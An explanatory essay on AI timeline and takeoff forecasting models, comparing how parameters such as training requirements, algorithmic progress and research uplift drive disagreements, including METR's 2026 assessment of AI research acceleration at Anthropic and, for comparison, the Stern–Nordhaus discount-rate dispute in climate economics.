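Byrnes thinks the second date has already passed and the first is still to come, while someone who thinks present methods are sufficient believes only the second is still to come. If the model included both dates, they could exchange inputs and see exactly where they differ.

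The discovery date would be hard to estimate, though. A fixed chance of discovery per year, the obvious input, can't put much more than half the probability between 5 and 25 years from now. The best fit, about 8% a year, gives a one-in-three chance of discovery within the first five years, and Byrnes was sceptical that it would happen so soon. His yearly chance would have to start low and rise, and he has little evidence about how quickly. In December 2025, Kokotajlo considered a similar approach, giving new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the slope of METR's time horizon trend.

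Byrnes also differs from the compute-anchored models in how evidence affects his forecast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) collects three estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the computation that language models need, all implying that it halves every six to eight months. In the worked example, replacing the three-year halving time with seven and a half months moves the neuroscientist's forecast from 2035 to early 2027. Byrnes argues that, to the extent these gains are real, they come from language models' reliance on large amounts of data and computation. A brain-like method wouldn't share that reliance, so the estimates give him no reason to expect such a method sooner.

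In an interview on the podcast *Doom Debates* (2026), Byrnes took back his earlier claim that language models would plateau, since chess programs also keep getting better at chess. He admitted that he would probably have been surprised by how much language models can do. But he still thinks they can't keep building new concepts on other new concepts for long, because most of their knowledge is in their weights, which don't change with what they read after training. The interviewer mentioned METR's measurements of time horizons as long as 14 hours. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier because of results like these, but Byrnes answered that AI does best on tasks that resemble its training data and struggles more the further it gets from them.

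Byrnes expects language models to help researchers find the new method only in the way that search engines and programming tools already do. Kokotajlo expects AI to contribute much more. In December 2025 he named two abilities that current methods might lack: learning continuously on the job, and learning from small amounts of data. He thought either could be a few years away, and that AI might automate most AI research without them. The faster research would soon produce new paradigms. One crux between him and Byrnes is whether AI built with current methods can find the next method, and none of the main models has an input for that.

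### If the new method also needs data centres

The best-known critics of language models also think something is missing. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) describes the views of two of them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), thinks the first human-level AI may come from deep learning but not from language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks it will combine deep learning with something else. Neither view implies a particular date, because the missing idea could come next year or in 40 years.

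Alexander argues that needing a new paradigm is no reason to expect a long delay. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its usual form, if the last big advance came *a* years ago,

chance of waiting more than t years for the next = a ÷ (a + t)

The design behind today's language models was nine years old when he wrote, and modern deep learning was about sixteen. The formula gives these waits:

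| Size of advance needed | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| As big as language models | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the left-hand column, which is about as soon as many people expect language models to get there unaided. But the same rule gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years even for the smaller advance. He thinks the real waits will be shorter, because the field has far more researchers than before and AI is starting to help them. The rule uses only each advance's age, so it is a weak basis for an argument in either direction.

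Alexander also argues that a new method could be scaled up faster than language models were. Five years passed between the invention behind language models and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the data centres to give a new method enormous amounts of computation almost at once. If language models stall, Alexander expects that companies will spend a few months trying alternatives, and that progress will then continue from the same point at the same rate. If he is right, extrapolating computation gives roughly the right date even though the method changes, and LeCun and Marcus could use a compute-anchored model after all.

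The record so far supports Alexander's view. Astral Codex Ten counts only two sharp bends in the trends that forecasters follow: one in the size of training runs around 2010, before Cotra's report, and one in time horizons around 2024, when developers began letting AI reason for longer before answering. The second bend was in a quantity her model didn't use, and was probably too small to matter across the twelve orders of magnitude it had to cover.

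This record is weaker evidence against Byrnes's view. He expects the new method to look unimportant until superintelligence is at most two years away, so he too would have predicted an unbroken trend in 2026. He also expects only perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work between the first impressive results and superintelligence, while *AI 2027* assumes millions.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will probably have a less efficient version of the same method, which a company with a large data centre could make useful more than a year earlier. Developers could also combine it with language models, which would blend it into the existing trends. The commenter estimated that a Go program needs 30 to 300 times more computation to get from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best human. If brain-like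 AI improves in a similar way, the amount of computation available affects when it arrives, and Byrnes's view becomes easier to represent. Byrnes replies that when a method doesn't learn by imitating human text, most of the hard work comes before it is useful at all.

### After the technology works

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that adoption will be slow because organisations take a long time to change how they work, even when a new technology is ready. The models mostly forecast an earlier stage. The Automated Coder can arrive inside a single company, and Davidson counts a task as one AI can "readily" automate if organisations could make the change within a year of making it a priority. Someone could therefore accept Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder and still expect the wider economy to take decades to change.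 An input swap would show no disagreement between that person and Kokotajlo, although they expect very different futures.

A person who thinks that laws, habits and institutions determine how fast AI is adopted needs a model of adoption, with a milestone such as the share of working hours that AI has taken over. Adding a fixed delay to the existing model's date doesn't capture this view. Suppose the worked example gives 2035 and a user adds 20 years for adoption, to get 2055. If the user then assumes that spending on training doubles every year, the date moves to mid-2051, but a person with this view would expect a much smaller change.

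Ege Erdil's case for longer timelines rests on the breadth of human work. A job involves many abilities, and an AI can do very well on tests of some of them while lacking others. A user of Davidson's model can represent part of this by raising the training requirement and widening the FLOP gap, which makes some tasks much harder to automate than others. But widening the gap also lowers the thresholds for the easiest tasks, which Erdil may have no reason to want.

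The AI Futures Model fits Erdil's view less well. Setting a very long required time horizon would give a late date, but each new METR result would then bring that date forward, and he doubts that test results are a good guide to how close AI is to replacing people. The spread of AI into unfamiliar kinds of work would be better evidence for someone with his view. Revenue, which the AI Futures Project added as an input in August 2026, partly reflects that spread, but a company can also earn a great deal from programmers alone.

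### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the calculation itself. He divides the question of timing into three parts: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first follows a trend that anyone can plot. He argues that ignorance of either of the others would ruin the forecast.

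Yudkowsky compares the biological anchors to a forecast based on power consumption. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently. Karnofsky replies that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and had begun to match insects at about an insect's power consumption. He thinks AI has roughly that record with computation.

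Cotra's model accounts for growing knowledge with a rate at which better algorithms reduce the training requirement. Yudkowsky tested this against history. If the requirement halves every two to three years, it fell about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021, so researchers should have been able to reproduce any AI achievement of 2021 with 2006 methods and fifty times as much computation. He thought this absurd, since in 2006 researchers could hardly train a network with more than a few layers. Assuming a faster rate would raise the multiple, but his point was that some old methods fail however much computation they get. He called inputs like this rate "tunable underdetermined parameters" and suspected that they had helped the model arrive at 30 years, which, according to an old joke, is how far away every forecast places human-level AI.

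The test on dates is hard even to apply to Yudkowsky, because he declined to name a median year, though he conceded that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* mentions that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. In the worked example, a requirement of 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP would reproduce that date, but through reasoning that Yudkowsky rejects.

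Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism was aimed at the assumption that developers would build transformative AI by the expensive method in Cotra's calculation, which she hadn't made. She argued that by the time they could afford that method, somebody might well have used it or found a cheaper one. If an unknown, more efficient method existed, her date would be too late, but the calculation would still be useful as a rough upper limit.

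Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument. An upper limit holds only if the computation-heavy route would work, and he thought it probably wouldn't. He suspected that a GPT-type language model, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to existing methods, with enough computation and decades of further research, probably would work. Their disagreement depends on this question, and later events have favoured Karnofsky. Language models have improved far beyond GPT-3, but developers have also changed how they train them, so nobody has run the exact experiment Yudkowsky described.

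Yudkowsky also noticed a tension in his own position. If the expensive route might not work at all, he couldn't also say that Cotra's calculation was bound to give too late a date. He responded by separating two claims, that the calculation provides very little information about timing and that he expects AI earlier for other reasons. Astral Codex Ten gives him credit for the second claim. Yudkowsky had reasoned that AI would arrive before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better first, and early success for deep learning now looks likely.

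Karnofsky agreed that if someone expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to biological anchors, as Yudkowsky did, the report gives them no positive argument for changing their mind. Swapping inputs would therefore have been pointless for the two men. They could have argued more usefully about whether existing methods would keep improving with scale, a question that new AI systems could help settle.

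A milder objection is that the models require more precision than anyone has. One critic of the *AI 2027* forecasts described a forecaster who has no good reason to set a median at 40 rather than 50. Entering a wide range around 45 doesn't help, because the range still has a single median. The critic would keep both values and report a range of forecasts. A user can do this by running the model once with each median, but the usual charts show only one curve per forecaster, so they can't display the result.

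### The case for an explicit model

Lifland defended the *AI 2027* model against this critic and others. He argued that any forecast that accounts for all the important factors needs some intuitive estimates, and that publishing them in a model makes the reasoning easier to examine than a vague justification would. He agreed that nobody can estimate the parameters precisely, but didn't think the work's value depended on that. He was more interested in giving people new frameworks for thinking about the problem.

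Making these models explicit has made them easier to criticize. titotal could criticize the superexponential curve because Lifland and Jurkovic had published the code that produced it, and Yudkowsky could test Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress against 2006 because she had written down a number. Nobody can check Yudkowsky's own expectation of AI before 2050 in this way. An explicit model can be useful even to people who reject it, as long as they say which step they reject and don't just enter whatever value produces the date they already expect.

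The model's builders also have doubts about its structure, especially for takeoff. In December 2025, Kokotajlo called the AI Futures Model the best available account of how AI might automate its own research, but added that few people had studied the subject and that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He wanted better estimates of some key parameters, but he expected little new evidence about takeoff in the coming year and thought the debate over how to model it mattered more at that stage. Two people who exchange takeoff inputs are therefore both relying on equations that he thought were still open to dispute.

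## Which parameters evidence has settled, and which it cannot yet

An input swap shows two people which number they should argue about, but evidence can't always settle the argument. Researchers can measure what a training run costs, but they can only estimate how much AI speeds up an engineer, because nobody can watch the same engineer do the same work with and without it. Nobody will know how much computation transformative AI requires until someone has trained it.

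| Parameter | Values in recent use |
|---|---|
| **Measured directly** | |
| Spending on the largest training run | grows 2 to 2.5 times a year |
| Computation per dollar | grows 35% to 60% a year |
| **Estimated with wide error** | |
| Algorithmic progress | 3 to 4 times a year, perhaps more |
| Coding uplift, spring 2026 | 1.04 to 4 |
| Returns to research: doublings of software quality per doubling of all past research | 1.25 to 3.2 |
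| How far labour can replace computation for experiments | ρ from −0.5 to 0 |
| **Known only afterwards** | |
| Training requirement | 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Time horizon the Automated Coder needs | 1 to 125 years |
| Coding uplift at the Automated Coder | 20 to 32 |

The discount rate in GATE is missing from the table because it depends on what people value, and no measurement of AI can settle it.

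### What five years of data changed

In 2025, John Crox reran the Full Takeoff Model with growth rates that Epoch AI had since measured, which moved the predicted date of full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. Astral Codex Ten uses his work to explain why the biological anchors forecast now looks about 20 years too late. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and prices, where the superforecasters had gone badly wrong. They made a smaller mistake by leaving out the growing length of training runs. Their big error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year, compared with about 200% in Epoch AI's data.

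Cotra started from the rate for image classifiers and slowed it down. Later research found that the measured rate is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and that the difference can be tenfold. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019, so her correction went in the wrong direction.

Crox and Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, give different figures for the yearly growth of effective compute:

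| | Assumed by the models | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Crox | 2.5 times | 12 times |
| Alexander | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The measured figures differ because Crox and Alexander use different growth rates for physical computation. Both include a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, but Crox multiplies it by four to five and Alexander by 3.6. Their assumed figures, 2.5 for Crox and 3.6 for Alexander, are harder to reconcile. Crox took his from the original version of the Full Takeoff Model's website, and it is close to the 2.2 implied by the worked example for Cotra's model. Alexander's is identical to his figure for the measured growth of physical computation, so he may have copied it from the wrong column.

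This affects how much of the error to attribute to algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between 30% and 200% is about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, but only about half of the gap between 2.5 and 12.

Crox's new date also depends on more than measured trends. Entering Epoch AI's growth rates moved full automation only to late 2034. He then lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³². To get this figure, he guessed that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimates of the distance from there to 100%. The lower requirement alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. Depending on the order, the measured trends account for three to five of those eleven years and the guess for six to eight. (The 2030 figure is an average over several scenarios, some of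 them slower.)

Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data, though he found that values from 1% to 10% gave fairly similar dates. Someone who accepts all of Epoch AI's measurements but keeps Davidson's requirement still gets a date of 2034.

People who agree about past spending on training runs can still disagree about whether investors will pay for spending to keep growing at the present pace. Crox assumed that growth would slow, because at that pace a leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for a single generation of AI soon after 2030.

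### How much AI speeds up engineers

Estimates of uplift in 2026 range from almost nothing to twelvefold:

| Evidence | Method | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR's developer study, February | Developers do some tasks with AI and others without, assigned at random | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Ryan Greenblatt's estimate | Private judgement about all AI research labour | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's survey, April | Staff estimate their own speed-up | 4 |
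| Anthropic's polls, October | Staff react with emoji in the company's chat | up to 12 |

METR's study is the only experiment here, but its figure is probably too low. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, METR thought that people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part, because they had the most to lose from doing half their tasks without it. Kokotajlo therefore treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. METR (2026) also had trouble measuring how long each task took developers who use several AI agents in parallel.

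Staff surveys probably err in the other direction. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing, and noted that it had struggled to get calibrated answers to such questions in the past. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

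Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose an engineer spends half her time coding, and AI makes her four times as fast at it. Her whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 times as long, so she is 1.6 times as fast overall. The staff's fourfold uplift and Greenblatt's 1.7 could therefore both be right if the staff were thinking only of coding.

Researchers may answer more carefully when asked what they would give up. OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would sacrifice to keep its latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computation or 40% of its staff. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the implied speed-up at about 1.3×. That estimate fits a rule that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so that losing 40% of the staff cancels out a speed-up of √(1/0.6) ≈ 1.3.

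By the same rule, a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up AI. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree. He also suspects that people who report being 12 times as productive would hesitate to say they were 1,100% more productive. But his comparison is weakened by the fact that OpenAI's question used working with GPT-5.2 as the baseline, not working without AI, so the 1.3 figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

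### METR's findings at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computation and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

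Readers can check only part of the case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Speed of progress since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
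| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

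Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation from METR's figures agrees:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

In August, this speed-up had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's simulations, the most aggressive of the group's. But how surprising it is depends on which of METR's figures is used. With 1.4 instead of 1.9, the speed-up from AI is only 1.3. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so 1.3 would hardly have surprised him.

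Anthropic also had trouble estimating the speed-up. Its public risk report in August put the figure below two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The difference mattered because a twofold speed-up is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

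### The revised forecasts

In August, Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, he and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change.

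One calculation put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Nine months earlier, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found overall progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. These comparisons use different quantities, so both can be true, but someone who followed only one would have formed a very different impression from someone who followed only the other.

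The new evidence also cast doubt on the smaller speed-up from early AI in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* of December 2025. Part of the reduction came from fixing a bug, and the new evidence doesn't affect that fix. The rest now looks like an overcorrection, if METR is right about the cause of the acceleration.

Tadepalli argues that METR's findings are weak evidence about superintelligence because they concern how fast AI is taking over AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that this could happen soon, but expect AI to have trouble collecting data in other fields afterwards. In the AI Futures Model, the step from automated AI research to expert ability in everything is more of the same progress, an assumption METR did not test.

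### From faster progress to faster researchers

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Effective training compute grows through better algorithms and more computation. Cotra estimates that if computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must become 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall growth rate. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up itself.

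**Experiments.** Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important:

research speed = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour must become four to nine times as productive to make research two to three times as fast.

Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the required uplift might be about 10 after several months of this, though she considers that very uncertain. Her figure is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

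The second and third steps rely on parameters that nobody has measured well. Cotra's square root is the case ρ = 0 of the equation Davidson used to combine tasks. Davidson's best guess for tasks was −0.5, which makes it harder for a plentiful input to replace a scarce one. Applying his value to labour and experiments, with equal weights, gives a very different result:

| Increase in research speed | Labour uplift needed if ρ = 0 | Labour uplift needed if ρ = −0.5 |
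|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 5.8 |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 | 14 |
| 3 times | 9 | 42 |
| More than 4 times | above 16 | impossible |

With ρ at −0.5, extra labour can make research at most four times as fast unless experiment compute also grows. The two values of ρ imply fairly similar speed-ups today but completely different ones if AI researchers become abundant, so a twofold acceleration at Anthropic is weak evidence for choosing between them.

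Estimates of the returns to research are just as far apart. In Davidson's model, each doubling of cumulative research doubles software quality 1.25 times. Lifland's December 2025 median for β, 0.315, implies 1/0.315 ≈ 3.2 doublings. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lifland's measure of research includes taste and Davidson's does not. But using one figure in the other model would give a very different forecast of how long an acceleration can last.

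### Why one surprise can't identify the faulty part

METR's finding showed that some parameter or equation in the AI Futures Model was probably wrong, but Lifland and colleagues could not tell which one. More effort might not have helped, because many different corrections produce the same speed-up.

Cotra's first two steps are enough to show this. Suppose that algorithms and computation contributed to past progress in the proportions Alexander gives, growing 3 and 3.6 times a year. These assumptions then lead to very different estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers:

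| Overall speed-up | Experiment compute, compared with its old trend | Importance of labour in research | Labour uplift implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | the same | 50% | 8.7 |
| 1.9 | twice as much | 50% | 4.3 |
| 1.9 | the same | 70% | 4.7 |
| 1.4 | the same | 50% | 3.5 |
| 1.4 | twice as much | 50% | 1.7 |

METR's public figures are consistent with every row. A forecaster who had entered an uplift of 2 could raise it to 8.7 in response to the news, or keep it at 2 and conclude that Anthropic had bought more chips for experiments.

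Tadepalli thinks the second explanation deserves much more weight. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the trend in experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's help. Tadepalli adds that a company should give its researchers more compute when they become more productive, because they can make better use of it. If Anthropic did this, uplift and experiment compute rose together, and it would be hard to tell how much each contributed, even with a long record of both.

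Other explanations involve little or no help from AI. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have been the cause. Anthropic's scores showed a similar change in late 2025. If each company sped up only once, Anthropic's acceleration could be a delayed effect of the same training method. In that case, there would be no reason to expect it to keep compounding.

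dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the AECI data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a moderate acceleration is harder to exclude.

These explanations imply different rates of future progress. If AI caused the acceleration, progress should speed up further as AI improves. If a new training method caused it, progress would continue at the new pace, while a jump in model size would contribute nothing more until the next jump. Another year of scores could help distinguish these explanations, but the forecasters expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to have arrived by then.

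Statistics offers a rule for distributing blame, but it doesn't solve the problem. If a model's output depends on its parameters in a roughly linear way, and the forecaster's uncertainties are independent bell curves, then

share of a surprise assigned to a parameter = output variance due to that parameter ÷ (total output variance + variance of the measurement error)

The rule assigns most of the surprise to whichever parameter the forecaster already thought could move the output most. This is reasonable, but it repeats the forecaster's earlier opinion and adds no evidence about which parameter was wrong. Two people with different ranges for the parameters would draw different conclusions from the same report. The rule assigns no surprise to an equation that the forecaster treated as certain, because that equation has no variance.

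### Filtering simulated futures

Lifland and colleagues could still forecast without finding the fault, by keeping only the simulations that matched their estimate of 1.7 for November.

The three-parameter uplift model shows what this filtering can and can't do. Take all eight combinations of Kokotajlo's August inputs and those of the imaginary sceptic, and suppose that ten months later a study finds an uplift between 3 and 4:

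| Uplift at the start | Doubling time | Uplift after 5 months | Uplift after 10 months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 3 | 5 | discard |
| 2 | 7 months | 2.6 | 3.7 | keep |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 2 | 3 | keep |
| 1.5 | 7 months | 1.8 | 2.3 | discard |

Each row represents two runs, one with an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder and one with 30. The study rules out both Kokotajlo's full set of inputs and the sceptic's, but it cannot distinguish between the two remaining explanations, a high start with slow growth and a low start with fast growth. An earlier measurement would tell them apart, since uplift after five months is 2.6 in one case and 2 in the other. Lifland and colleagues used the same idea when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

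Neither measurement helps determine whether the Automated Coder needs an uplift of 20 or 30. Both values are still possible in every remaining row, and no number of measurements of present uplift would rule either out.

Filtering the full model has further problems. Fewer than 400 out of 10,000 of Kokotajlo's runs would remain. These come from the edge of his distributions, where several inputs are unusual at once, and forecasters rarely think as hard about the edges of a range as about its middle. If an equation is wrong, the remaining runs will be those whose unusual inputs happen to offset the error. They will match November's speed-up but may go wrong soon afterwards.

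Someone could check one result of the surviving runs. In the median case, AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median human researcher at the company. If Anthropic's researchers said that its AI was still much worse than that at choosing experiments, that would be a reason to distrust the filtered median of February 2027. The simpler models that the group added don't depend on this result about research taste. One extends the recent rise in the extra uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already contributing a year earlier.

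### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Later in November, OpenAI published a more direct measurement of progress. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. More computation and better algorithms both lower the loss, so it is a natural measure of effective compute.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

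Someone who took this as a measurement of algorithmic progress would have to raise that parameter enormously. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. In this account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. When it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of accumulated research took effect at once, and the company could also use computing power it had been unable to use before. At the old rate, two years of progress would lower the loss by only 0.044, a little over a third of the fall in nine months. gw's explanation therefore depends heavily on the added computing power, or on the same problem having made the old rate unusually slow.

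Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index departs from its trend when the loss does. To explain this difference, METR's researchers hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which the loss does not capture.

Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's and gave this as one drawback of relying on loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of o3's further training after pretraining. A forecaster who knows a model's loss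 exactly can therefore still be unsure what to enter for effective compute.

### What only the outcome can show

Evidence about the third group of parameters is mostly one-sided. If developers exceed an estimated training requirement and transformative AI does not appear, the estimate was too low. Until they reach that level, they learn little about whether the estimate is right.

Evidence cannot yet settle the time horizon required for an Automated Coder, on which Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed in April. METR had measured a horizon of about three hours for the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Reaching Kokotajlo's requirement of one working year, or 2,000 hours, would take more than nine doublings, or about three years at his constant rate of one doubling every four months. Lifland's requirement of 125 years would take seven more doublings. Measurements of horizons below one year cannot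 show which requirement is correct, although the arrival of the Automated Coder before the horizon reached one year would show that both were too high.

The horizon is also becoming harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

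Data from real work can narrow the question a little. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from test scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for how AI performs on their own research tasks. At 80% success, the estimates from tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For an AI to handle real projects of a given length, its horizon on tests may therefore have to be about five doublings longer than those projects, which would take 20 months at Kokotajlo's rate. Lifland's 2025 requirement already included a similar allowance, a factor of 20.

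Naam's comparison helps convert between tests and real work. It doesn't show the length of the real projects for which an AI company will need its last human engineers. Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed about that length.

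## The discount-rate dispute in climate economics

Climate economists traced a large disagreement to a few inputs long before AI forecasters tried to do the same. The dispute was about how quickly to cut greenhouse gas emissions. In 2005 the British chancellor, Gordon Brown, asked Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, to review the economics of climate change. Ackerman (2007) notes in *Debating Climate Economics* that nothing in Stern's background suggested he would depart radically from earlier work. But in late 2006 Stern called for deep cuts starting almost at once. He estimated that these cuts would cost about 1% of GDP a year and prevent losses equivalent to 5% to 20%. Most economists who had modelled the problem preferred to start with small cuts and increase them over several decades.

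Both sides relied on *integrated assessment models*, which combine a model of economic growth with a simple model of the climate. Production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming destroys some of what the economy produces. In the original version of DICE, developed by William Nordhaus of Yale University, 2.5°C of warming costs about 1% of GDP. The damage grows with the square of the warming, so 5°C costs about 4%. Cutting emissions also costs money. DICE finds the path of cuts that maximizes people's welfare over time, much as the planner in GATE finds the best investments, and calculates the carbon price that would bring about those cuts.

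### The Ramsey rule

People pay for emissions cuts now and get most of the benefit a century or more later. The result therefore depends on the *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which a future gain or loss shrinks when the model converts it to today's value. Economists usually start from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = δ + η × g

The first term, δ, is *pure time preference*, the rate at which people's welfare counts for less only because they live later. At Stern's 0.1% a year, the welfare of people living a century from now counts 90% as much as ours, while at Nordhaus's 1.5% it counts 23% as much. Stern set the rate above zero only because humanity might die out.

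The second term reflects the expectation that future people will be richer. Consumption per person grows at the rate g, and η, the *elasticity of marginal utility*, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
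| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |

Suppose climate change will cause a loss of $1 trillion in 100 years. At Stern's rate, preventing that loss is worth about $250 billion today, since 1.014¹⁰⁰ is about 4. At Nordhaus's rate, preventing it is worth less than $5 billion, since 1.055¹⁰⁰ is about 211. Stern and Nordhaus could agree completely about the climate and still differ by a factor of more than 50 on how much to spend.

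Changing Stern's inputs one at a time shows where the difference comes from:

| Change to Stern's inputs | Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Growth of 2% | 2.1% | $125 billion |
| Elasticity of 2 | 2.7% | $70 billion |
| Pure time preference of 1.5% | 2.8% | $63 billion |
| All three | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

Pure time preference attracted the most moral argument, but it accounts for only about a third of the gap between the two discount rates. The elasticity accounts for 40% and growth for 26%, averaged over every order in which the three inputs can be replaced. Growth accounts for only about a tenth if the loss is a fixed share of GDP instead of a fixed sum, because faster growth then increases both the loss and the rate at which it is discounted.

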